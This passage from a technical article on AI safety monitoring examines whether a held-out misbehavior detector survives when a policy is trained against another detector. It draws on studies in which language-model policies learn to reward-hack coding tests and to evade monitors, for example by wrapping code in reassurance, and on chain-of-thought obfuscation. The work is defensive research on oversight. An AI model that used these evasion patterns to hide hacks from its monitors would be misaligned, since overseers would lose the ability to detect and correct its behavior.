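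*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) contains a real example, although it concerns users trying to get harmful answers from a model. Researchers searched for prompts that worked on one generation of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on other generations. When they counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, 14% to 52% of the attempts transferred. When they counted only answers that a judge found harmful, 1.4% to 7.9% transferred. An earlier version of the paper reported the higher figures as the transfer rates.

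Searching also tends to collect cases that people disagree about. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took standard language tests and removed the questions that simple classifiers built on a language model could answer. Human annotators had agreed less often on the remaining questions, and agreement was lower still when the language model was stronger. Some of these questions may have been truly hard, and others ambiguous or mislabeled. A developer who searches against a strong detector A could end up with the same mixture.

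For coding agents, hidden tests are one source of independent evidence. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for agents that cheat on programming tasks, combines them with language-model judges because each can be wrong. Hidden tests can miss a cheat if they don't cover enough of what the program should do. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a developer who examines only successful programs would overlook them. When the hidden tests and the judges disagree, someone has to read the case.

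Deception is harder to confirm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient. Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the two strongest independent judges agreed at a kappa of 0.80, but the responses had no true labels to check the judges' answers against. The difficulty of confirming deception is another reason to label what an agent did instead of why it did it.

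### What unlabeled disagreement can tell a developer

Confirmation is expensive, so a developer may be tempted to skip it and simply count how often the two detectors disagree. Let an error be either a miss or a false alarm. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding the two detectors' errors therefore counts each disagreement once and each joint error twice:

$$e_A+e_B=d+2e_{AB}$$

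Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the error rates, *d* is the disagreement rate and $e_{AB}$ is the rate of joint errors. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same identity in terms of agreement. In the worked table, 10% + 10% = 12% + 2 × 4%. The identity also holds for the earlier version of the table with 10,000 good cases added, where the detectors' 400 errors equal 318 disagreements plus twice the 41 joint errors.

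The joint error rate can't be negative, so the two detectors' error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 12% of cases, at least one detector is wrong on 6% or more. But they would also disagree on 12% of cases if they shared no errors, or if both were wrong on the same 40% of cases and their error rates added up to 92%. The disagreement rate therefore doesn't show how often both detectors are wrong, and the developer most needs to know about those cases.

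Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, found a slightly higher floor for two models that come from the same training method:

$$e\ \ge\ \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

For a disagreement rate of 12%, this gives an average error of at least 6.4%, compared with the true 10% in the worked table. The bound falls short for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for shared failures. In their notation, the expected disagreement is 2(E[*t*] − E[*t*²]), twice the gap between the error rate and the joint error rate, so many pairs of these rates give the same disagreement. Madani and colleagues warn that the bound can be far too low when mistakes are frequent and correlated.

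In practice, disagreement is often more informative than these bounds suggest. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) explains that two trained networks can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their test error, but that the observed rate was close to the test error itself. By the identity, two networks with equal error rates disagree at that rate when half of each network's errors are shared. This result comes from ordinary test data, and a developer has no reason to expect it in cases chosen because they fool A.

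On confirmed cases from a successful search, A's error rate is 100%, so the disagreement rate equals B's catch rate. Without confirmation, the disagreement rate doesn't determine B's catch rate. Suppose a search returns 200 transcripts that A scores as innocent, and B flags 70 of them, for a disagreement rate of 35%. If 125 of the 200 are misbehavior and B flagged 50 of those, its catch rate is 40%. If only 50 are misbehavior and B flagged all of them, its catch rate is 100%. To measure the catch rate, reviewers must check the transcripts B passed as well as those it flagged, preferably without knowing which ones B flagged.

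Platanios and colleagues' method doesn't avoid this work. When errors may be dependent, it chooses the solution closest to independence. After a search, it could therefore assume that the shared misses the developer was looking for don't exist.

### Swapping the roles

The developer then repeats the search against B and runs A on the cases found. Suppose B's catch rate falls from 60% to 40% on cases found against A, while A's falls only from 60% to 55% on cases found against B. If the two searches were equally thorough, these results favor training against B and holding back A.

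A large gap doesn't prove that the two detectors share a particular flaw, because the search may have found cases that are hard for any detector. Phang and colleagues saw both effects in their tests of 18 language models. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. A model also usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter used its own pretrained base. A developer can separate the two effects by scoring the found cases with a third detector, C, built differently from A and B. If C's catch rate falls as much as B's, replacing B with C won't help much.

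The swap can also show that a search found little or nothing specific to its target. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) searched against each of several defenses meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, then tried each search's 100 final prompts on every defense. The defense being tested explained 97.7% of the variation in success rates, and the search that produced the prompts explained 0.7%. When one defense that blocked almost everything was left out, prompts got past their own target 71.7% of the time and past other defenses 69.5% of the time.

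The searches here had adapted so little to their targets that there was almost nothing to transfer, even though researchers usually read high success rates against other defenses as evidence of transfer. Of the prompts found by searching against the strongest defense, only 3% got past it, while 78% worked on a model with no defense. These figures come from a single replicate, but they suggest checking, before scoring anything with B, that A's miss rate is clearly higher on what the search produces than on what the same searcher produces without A's scores.

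More effective searches can give the opposite pattern. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports that images altered to fool one detector mostly fooled others with a similar architecture, and always left at least one detector almost unaffected. When few images transfer in such an experiment, that is better evidence that the detectors' errors are independent, because the search is known to have fooled the detector it targeted.

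### Near-copies, habits and stopping too early

A search can return hundreds of cases that contain only a few ideas. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this by training one language model to get harmful answers from another, in three runs with different random seeds. The share of attempts that were near-copies of another attempt at the same task rose from 0–4.5% at the start to 13–21% at the end. The real repetition may be greater, because rewordings of one idea can fall below the similarity cutoff for near-copies.

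The usual correction is to treat each run, or each group of similar cases, as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if results within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation. With *m* cases per cluster and a correlation of ρ within clusters, *n* cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten runs that each produce 20 cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between B's verdicts within a run, are worth about 19. If B catches 40% of the 200 cases, the margin of error is then about 22 percentage points on either side instead of 7. Even this may be too optimistic with so few runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation can fail on clustered questions and on sets of fewer than a few hundred.

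Different runs can also end up finding different kinds of tricks. In Tava's experiment, one family of approaches made up 79% of the successes at the end of the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third. If B caught 20% of cases from that family and 70% of all others, its overall catch rate would be 31% on the first run's cases and 54% on the third's, even though only the seed had changed. Reporting B's catch rate separately for each kind of trick avoids part of this problem. Using several searchers, including people, also helps, since a policy in training may find tricks that one searcher never tries.

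A search that stops early may miss important cases. After four of Tava's 12 rounds, the searcher's first attempt succeeded on 42%, 4% and 35% of tasks in the three runs. By the end, it succeeded on 85%, 58% and 77%. A developer who stopped the second run after four rounds would have concluded that the target was very hard to fool. The kinds of success also changed. Across all runs, one family grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

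Plotting B's catch rate against the amount of searching helps show whether the rate has leveled off. The developer should set the length of the search in advance, because stopping when B's catch rate looks good lets B's results influence the search. Tava decided to stop after seeing intermediate results and notes that this can make the reported intervals too optimistic.

### Anthropic's probe and classifiers

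Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compares detectors on cases that people found by searching. The detectors were meant to catch users trying to extract dangerous information, such as help with making weapons, rather than misbehavior by the model, but the question of whether two detectors make different mistakes is the same.

The cases were about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people whom Anthropic had invited to try to get past its safeguards. The detectors had not been trained on any exchanges from these red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4, with two external detectors. These were separate language models, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations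 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger external detector's scores was lower than that between the two external detectors' scores, even though the probe was trained on labels from another language-model detector. For each pair, the team then took a weighted average of the two scores and counted how many harmful exchanges got through. The probe paired with the larger external detector let the fewest through, and substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external detectors brought only a modest gain.

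For failures of the model itself, Feng and colleagues found that their detectors of unfamiliar text raised the catch rate, but that combining several detectors of the same type barely helped because their outputs were highly correlated. Both results support building B by a different method. They are weaker evidence that low correlation makes a pair good. Across 276 pairs of detectors, Jha found that the correlation between two detectors' scores barely predicted how much the pair improved on its better member (rank correlation 0.05).

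The Anthropic comparison also has limits that matter for a held-out detector. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights to minimize successful attacks on the same exchanges they used to report the result. This favors the pairs somewhat, though equal weights did almost as well for the pair that combined the probe with the larger external detector. Each pair used a weighted average of its detectors' scores rather than acting when either detector raised a flag, so the result isn't a joint miss rate. The correlation covers all the exchanges, most of which the detectors handled correctly. Only the attacks a probe misses can show how well a second detector backs it up, and the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, or roughly 100 if that is a share of all 7,000.

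Most importantly, the exchanges were fixed before the comparison began. Nobody searched for exchanges that fooled the probe and then scored them with an external detector, or the reverse, and nobody trained a policy against either detector. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, came closer to a search in one direction by testing probes partly on prompts that red-teamers had found while attacking other detectors. The probes did well, but the team warned that they might do worse under direct attack, in part because a probe reads the activations of the model the attacker is manipulating.

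Anthropic later had red-teamers attack a finished system that screened every exchange with a probe and, when an exchange looked suspicious, combined the probe's score with an external detector's. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious weakness. This is good evidence for the combined system, but because the red-teamers were attacking both detectors at once, it doesn't show how often the external detector would have caught attacks tailored to the probe alone.

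## Training against one detector and measuring the other

The searches described so far change which cases B scores but don't change the policy. To test directly whether B catches the misbehavior that survives training against A, a developer trains a policy against A and uses B to score the misbehavior it still produces. Aether Research, an AI safety group, did this in 2026 with six detectors. Each run used one detector to penalize the policy and the others only for measurement.

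### The Aether experiment

The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. Aether trained it by reinforcement learning on programming problems where the task score depended only on whether the code passed a public test. A program that just returns the answer the test expects does as well as one that solves the problem. Such programs are called hacks, and they are the misbehavior cases in this experiment. The reward was

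$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda S_A$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the code passes the test and 0 if it fails, $S_A$ is detector A's suspicion score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many runs used a λ of 1. Others used 0.5, or raised λ steadily from 0 to 1.

In runs that stayed honest, the task score peaked at about 60%. If A gives honest code a score of 0, honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, and a hack that A scores at $S_A$ earns 1 − λ$S_A$. Hacking therefore earns more than honest work when $S_A$ is below 0.4 with a λ of 1, or below 0.8 with a λ of 0.5. These thresholds are higher early in training, when the policy solves fewer problems honestly. A small length penalty also slightly favored hacks, because they are shorter.

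Four of the six detectors used two language models to rate suspicion from 0 to 10. The weaker model, Anthropic's Haiku 3, had an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks, and the stronger one, DeepSeek's chat model, had 0.99. Aether used each model in two versions, one that read only the policy's output and one that also read its chain of thought. The other two detectors were linear probes. Aether trained one on human-written solutions and hacks for these problems, and the other, a deception probe, on examples from outside the task.

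Aether ran the policy's text, followed by a question about whether the author had been cheating, through a frozen copy of the original model. It then applied the probes to that copy's activations rather than the policy's own. A probe could therefore get worse only because the text had changed, not because the policy had come to represent deception differently internally.

Aether also ran controls with no penalty. The team needed these to distinguish the effect of training against A from the effect of training on a task that rewards hacks.

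### Measuring separation and transfer

The simplest measure is the mean suspicion of hacks, $\mu_{\text{hack}}$. If it falls, the policy has evaded the detector. But a lower mean doesn't show whether the detector can still tell hacks from honest code, so Aether also measured *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average hack and the average honest program in standard deviations. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing where language models come from, writes it out for two groups with different spreads:

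$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{hack}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{hack}}^2+\sigma_{\text{honest}}^2)/2}}$$

If both sets of scores are normally distributed, *d′* is a rescaled AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A *d′* of 0 is random guessing. The weaker language model's AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a *d′* of 1.8, and the stronger model's 0.99 to a *d′* of 3.3. A loss of 1.8 would therefore reduce the weaker detector to random guessing but leave the stronger one usable, with a *d′* of 1.5.

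Equal losses of *d′* can also correspond to quite different losses of AUROC. A fall in *d′* from 3.75 to 3.29 lowers the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.990, while a fall of the same size from 1.25 lowers it from 0.81 to 0.71. High values of *d′* are also hard to estimate reliably. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models recognize AI-written text, computes *d′* from the AUROC and notes that the number of cases then limits how high *d′* can go. The limit is 3.64 for 100 pairs of texts. By the same rule, measuring a *d′* of 3.75 takes at least 125 hacks and 125 honest programs. With fewer, a very good detector and a perfect one get the same value, so early degradation may go unnoticed.

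To measure transfer, Aether used the slope of a regression. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in the two detectors' mean suspicion of hacks when the policy trains against A. The usual least-squares slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_A)}$$

The slope estimates how far B falls when A falls by one unit. In Aether's illustration, mean suspicion falls from 0.90 to 0.80 for the weak output-only detector (A) and from 0.80 to 0.789 for the deception probe (B), so the slope is 0.11. The same calculation with *d′* in place of mean suspicion shows whether the two detectors degrade together.

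The slope from training against A can differ from the slope from training against B, because the two come from different runs. The slope also doesn't measure how often A falls, so a pair can have a slope of 1 and still be safe to use if training hardly ever moves A.

### When a new threshold helps

Suppose B's scores average 0.7 on hacks and 0.4 on honest code, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, and the threshold is 0.55. The table shows three effects that training against A might have on B's scores. In the last column, the developer has moved the threshold to bring false alarms back to 7%.

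| | Honest mean | Hack mean | *d′* | Misses | False alarms | Misses after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Evaded only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 69% | 0.02% | 7% |
| Degraded only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 7% | 69% | 69% |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 7% | 69% |

A detector that the policy has only evaded still ranks hacks above honest code as well as before, so moving its threshold restores the old error rates. No threshold can restore those rates for a degraded detector, because its scores for hacks and honest code now overlap.

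*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), on how language models decide when to act, separates the same two quantities with formulas from signal detection theory. Here *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. In the "evaded only" row, *c* goes from 0 to 2 while *d′* stays at 3.

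Resetting the threshold requires examples of honest code from the trained policy, because code from the original policy would give the same threshold as before. Such examples may be scarce if the trained policy now hacks most of the time. If a detector gives only whole-number ratings and scores nearly everything 0, no threshold can separate those scores.

In Aether's data, mean suspicion moved together across detectors more than *d′* did. It may therefore be easier to evade a held-out detector than to reduce its ability to distinguish misbehavior from normal behavior, in which case a new threshold would restore many of these detectors. The team was unsure how seriously to take this pattern.

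### What transferred

Aether calculated the changes in mean suspicion and *d′* using only runs in which more than 10% of programs were hacks at some point, because runs with almost no hacks have too few to average. It calculated the slopes using all the runs.

Evasion learned against either version of the weak language model transferred well to the other. A developer therefore gains little by training against a model that reads only outputs and holding out the same model reading the chain of thought as well. The held-out version still reads the disguised output, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against an output monitor can make the reasoning look safe too.

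The policy rarely evaded the strong language model, and it learned to hack only when the penalty was very low. Evasion transferred less strongly and less certainly between detectors of different types. Training against language models led to mild evasion of the probes, and training against probes sometimes led to evasion of the language models, though this seemed less common and the intervals were wide.

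The degradation results were less orderly. Most detectors lost some *d′* even in the control runs, probably because the programs changed as the policy hacked more. Aether subtracted this loss from the loss in the other runs, which is the right correction but adds noise. Suppose B's *d′* falls by 0.8 when the policy trains against A and by 0.3 in the controls, each with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is 0.5, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3.

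After the subtraction, training against a probe degraded all the language-model detectors quite strongly, possibly more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weak language model degraded the probes. The team could not have predicted whether either kind of training would degrade or improve the other detectors. In some cases, the detector used in the reward degraded less than detectors outside it, and the team could not explain why.

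Training against the strong language model seemed to make most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest code. The 10% rule may account for part of this improvement, because the runs with enough hacks to count were mostly those with a low penalty, where the policy gained little by disguising its hacks.

### The slopes from the strong detector

Training rarely lowered the strong detector's suspicion score, but when it did, the weak detector's score fell at least as much. The slope from either strong version to the weak detector was about 1 or more. The slopes from the weak detector to the others were much lower, though not zero. There may have been some transfer from the probes to the weak language model, but the 90% interval included zero.

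These slopes make it hard to choose B. If A is the strong detector, the policy will usually stop hacking, but in the rare run where it learns to evade A, a weak B has probably failed too. If A is the weak detector, the policy is much more likely to learn evasion, so the developer will need the strong detector, which makes a good B. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this as a decision about which measures to use in training and which to save for evaluation. Aether's results suggest training against the strong detector only if another one, about as strong and with a low slope from A, is available for evaluation.

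The slopes of 1 also come from very small changes in score. A hack that got past the strong detector often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. The claim that fooling the strong detector completely would fool all the others is an extrapolation from these small changes, as Aether acknowledges. The linear extrapolation can't hold exactly either, because with a slope of 1.2, a weak detector that starts at 0.9 reaches zero when the strong one has fallen by 0.75, and it can't fall further.

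Small movements also make a slope hard to estimate. Its standard error is

$$SE(\beta)=\frac{s}{SD(\Delta_A)\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where *s* is the scatter around the fitted line and *n* the number of runs. Suppose there are ten runs, the scatter is 0.05, and A's changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. An estimated slope of 1 then has a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.13. If A's changes have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3. To measure the slope from a strong detector properly, a developer would need runs in which the policy really does beat it, perhaps by starting with a low penalty or by giving the policy examples of evasive hacks.

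### A run in which honest code looked guilty

In at least one run, held-out detectors got worse even though the policy did not evade them. Aether trained the policy against the weak language model that could read the chain of thought, and the policy learned to surround its code with constant reassurance. The weak detectors' suspicion of hacks fell to nearly zero. The strong detectors still rated hacks as suspicious, but they began to rate honest code as suspicious too, because the policy surrounded it with the same reassurance.

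The *d′* of the strong detector that read the chain of thought fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes ended up scoring everything as suspicious, and their *d′* fell to about zero.

An AUROC of 0.81 would be a severe loss for a working detector, although Aether calls the strong detectors slightly degraded. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads that training did not change, a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms caught 92% of hacks before training. After training, the same threshold would still catch 92% of hacks but would also flag 57% of honest programs. A threshold reset to allow 1% false alarms would catch 14% of hacks.

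A developer would notice this kind of failure more easily than evasion, because it sharply increases the number of flags. But a developer who assumes that the detector has become oversensitive and raises the threshold will lose most of the true positives.

How much the loss matters also depends on what B is used for. *d′* compares programs written by the same policy. A developer who only wants to know whether the trained policy hacks at all might be well served by a detector that rates everything the policy writes as suspicious, because this policy does hack. But the detector would rate an honest policy with the same habit of reassurance as equally suspicious. Aether is considering measuring how often B, applied at the end of training, would fail to expose a policy that hacks, which is closer to this use. Each run gives only one result, so the measure requires many runs.

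### How far the results reach

Aether trained one starting model a few dozen times in one environment, and advises against relying heavily on any single number. The general findings look more reliable, especially the finding that training that fools a strong language model detector tends to fool a weaker one too. The environment was also simple, with single-turn tasks and one obvious way to cheat.

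The experiment doesn't show how survival relates to the statistics in the earlier sections. Aether says it ignored the other sense of "uncorrelated", in which B catches what A misses on a given set of cases. The team thinks the two senses may be related, and that joint misses might help predict which detectors degrade together, but it did not compute joint misses for its six detectors.

A second direct test agrees with Aether's on the main point. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on harder coding problems, where it could cheat by replacing the function that was supposed to test its code. The policy did not write a chain of thought. The penalty came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and three other large language models served as held-out detectors. Over three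 training seeds, accuracy changed as follows:

| Detector | Role | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | A | −43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | B | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | B | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | B | −30% | −48% to −12% |

Each held-out detector lost between 70% and 80% as much accuracy as A did. These ratios suggest much stronger transfer between models from four different companies than Aether found from its weak detector to its strong one, although they are not regression slopes. The intervals are too wide to rank the three detectors. Wong and colleagues caution that the drop may come from inadequate detectors or prompts. All four models used the same prompt, so a developer who gave B its own instructions might see less transfer. Accuracy at a fixed threshold reflects both evasion and degradation, so the figures don't show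 how much of the loss a new threshold would recover.

When Wong and colleagues penalized the policy with a probe on its own activations, the activations moved, an effect that Aether's frozen copy left out. The team scored the same text with the trained policy's activations and with the original model's, and called the difference representation drift. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the difference averaged −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to −0.12. The team had trained probes on five layers but used only the layer 22 probe for the penalty. Suspicion dropped clearly on that layer and somewhat on layer 18, did not change on layer 9, and rose slightly on layers 27 and 35. A probe on a distant layer could therefore have served as detector B for this change in activations, though not necessarily for changes in the text.

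Drift can occur even in runs without hacks, which Aether's 10% rule would exclude. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on outputs from three earlier unpenalized runs. When they used it as a penalty, it suppressed hacking even with new seeds, but the activations still drifted by −0.32. A developer who looked only at the hack rate would have called these runs a success and missed that the probe had become less reliable.

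### When there are no labels to settle it

Both experiments had an independent way to tell hacks from honest code. The same kind of test has been run on the quality of written answers, which nobody can check by running them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on scores from 1.7-billion-parameter judges (A) and held back a 120-billion-parameter judge (B). All the policies eventually earned very high scores from the judge they were trained on. When A did not reason before answering, B's scores fell to a very low point. When A did reason, B's scores rose higher at first and then declined less. In both cases, B's scores showed that the gain in A's scores was not real.

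A policy trained against one detector can also learn to fool the held-out one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading, describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced answers that fooled the held-out judge. Those answers reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. If A and B both approve, a developer can't tell from their scores whether the policy has improved or has fooled them both.

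One precaution is to check B against people. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three frontier models as its held-out panel and compared them with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. The comparison shows how well the panel grades ordinary answers, but answers from a policy under training may be harder to grade.

A shared definition of good work can also hide a failure from both judges. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes medical training runs in which, among the rubric items a weak judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. A held-out detector with the same list of forbidden behaviors as detector A could have the same problem, however well it applies the list.

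### Checking B during a run

A developer who checks B only at the end of training may find that it has already failed. Aether saw detectors degrade gradually during training, so a few checks along the way are more likely to catch the decline. Joshua Clymer, who wrote one of the project proposals behind the experiment, thinks it plausible that a few training steps can do only limited damage and that making a detector useless might take many hundreds. That would leave time to notice, but perhaps not much, since the runs by Wong and colleagues lasted 400 steps and A had lost much of its accuracy by the end.

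Checking only at the end of training also does not show the order of events. In the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks whose text the probe already misjudged, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. Both changes were present at the last checkpoint, but an early check would have found the policy starting to hack before its activations shifted.

However, each check gives the developer a chance to select on B. A developer who compares ten checkpoints and keeps the one B scores as least suspicious is doing best-of-*n* selection against B. Restarting a run whenever B flags it is milder, since it works like the filter in MacDermott's example. Adjusting the reward or the data each time B flags a run, then trying again, comes close to training against B by hand.

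The developer can avoid most of this by saving checkpoints and samples at fixed intervals and scoring them with B only after the run is over. This shows B's decline over the whole run without influencing the policy, but it can't stop a run that is going wrong. If B has to be able to stop the run, the developer should set the schedule of checks and the stopping rule beforehand and report how many runs B stopped. The rule also has to account for repeated checks, because twenty independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would stop 18% of runs with nothing wrong.

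It helps to separate checks on the policy from checks on the detector. If the developer has labeled hacks and honest programs from the current policy, they can track B's *d′* during training without checking whether the policy passes. If *d′* falls, a clean result from B at the end will deserve less trust. A rise in B's scores on honest code is also a useful warning. In the run with the constant reassurance, that rise would have appeared while B still scored hacks as high as before.

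Companies also repeat such checks from one model to the next. OpenAI says that it avoids strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought, continually evaluates how well detectors can use it, and will publish the results for its frontier reasoning models. It has added these results to its earlier reports on o3, GPT-5 and two later versions. Repeated checks can reveal a slow decline that no single run would show, but over the years they are also subject to the mild selection pressure that MacDermott described.

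With three detectors, a developer can train against A, use B to decide when to stop, and hold C back until the end. C's scores then don't affect which model is selected, but training against A could still teach the model to evade C. The developer therefore still needs evidence that C can distinguish hacks from honest work after that training.

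## How training against one detector reaches another

Training against A never uses B's scores, so it can affect B's results only by changing the policy. In the policy-gradient methods that developers normally use, A's score affects the policy only as one number in the reward, which makes the answer the policy has just given more or less likely. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* explains, in a review of research on training against probes, that this update doesn't directly teach the policy to give the same answer with different activations. Over many updates, though, the policy starts to write different answers, and B then scores those answers.

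Independence on fixed cases is a fact about the old answers. Once training changes the mix of misbehavior, B can fail in several ways.

### Features that both detectors use

Two detectors may both rely on a feature that is too rare in the test set to raise the correlation between their scores much. Suppose that a reassuring explanation lowers each detector's score by 2 standard deviations, that 1% of hacks contain one, and that the scores are otherwise independent. The correlation is then about 0.04. If training against A teaches the policy to add an explanation to every hack, B's score also falls by 2 standard deviations. If B caught 90% of hacks before, it would now catch about 24%.

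Wong and colleagues looked for such features in the hacks their policy wrote when a language-model detector penalized it. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of these hacks, compared with 5% in runs without a penalty. Labeled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. The detector missed hacks with these features only slightly more often (the correlations with its accuracy were about −0.03), so no single feature explains much of the evasion. Similar features may have misled the three held-out language models.

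The team also simulated detectors with no features to exploit by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the policy could not learn which hacks the detector would miss. Real detectors, however, make errors that follow a pattern, so B is at risk if its errors follow the same pattern as A's, even when that pattern rarely appears in the test set.

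### A shift toward cases that every detector finds hard

Some misbehavior is hard for almost any detector, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, and training against A makes it more common. A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Let *w(x)* be the share of misbehavior that is of kind *x*, and let $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$ be the detectors' chances of missing it. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind by A's chance of missing it. After *k* rounds, B's miss rate is

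$$P_k(B\text{ misses})=\frac{\sum_x w(x)\,t_A(x)^k\,t_B(x)}{\sum_x w(x)\,t_A(x)^k}$$

if the detectors' misses are independent within each kind. At *k* = 0 this is B's ordinary miss rate, and at *k* = 1 it is B's miss rate on the cases A missed.

Now suppose each detector misses 10% of ordinary misbehavior and 95% of one rare kind, which makes up 1 case in 10,000. In a test set of 10,000 cases, the developer should expect about 101 joint misses, when independence predicts 100. Nobody could detect that difference, but training amplifies it:

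| Rounds of training | Share of the rare kind | B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% |
| 4 | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 89% | 85% |
| 6 | 99% | 94% |

If B missed only 10% of the rare kind, its miss rate would stay at 10% throughout. B's final miss rate depends on how often it misses the kind of misbehavior that A misses most, however rare that kind was at the start. Real training can also produce kinds of misbehavior that were absent from the original sample, and this formula doesn't include them.

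### Changes that need no penalty

Training can also make B worse by changing the policy for reasons unrelated to A, as happened in the control runs that Aether describes in *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes a larger effect in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study that used the same kind of coding task. As models learned to hardcode answers, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also called hardcoding acceptable in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. A new probe trained on hardcoding itself still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the activations still distinguished hacks from honest code, but not in the way the general probes were trained to detect. This drift occurred without any penalty, and adding a probe penalty did not increase it.

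Detectors that read the chain of thought can also fail without a penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while mostly reasoning about how to stay within it. Across all three tasks, a language model reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. It performed poorly throughout training, so the models' reasoning rarely revealed the misbehavior even as they were learning it.

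Fine-tuning on harmless text can have a similar effect. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different personas. They then gave the model hidden side tasks and scored a detector by multiplying the share of side-task runs it caught by the share of innocent runs it did not flag. After fine-tuning, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.68, and to 0.22 when they also prompted the model to hide its reasoning about the side task.

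The evidence from frontier models is more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and found that the chain of thought became easier to monitor early in training, after which its monitorability changed little. OpenAI notes that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could behave differently.

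### Feedback spillover

Penalizing something in a model's output also suppresses it in the chain of thought, an effect called feedback spillover. This undermines the natural plan of training against a detector that reads only outputs and holding back one that reads the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks et al., 2025) traces the effect to two parts of the policy gradient.

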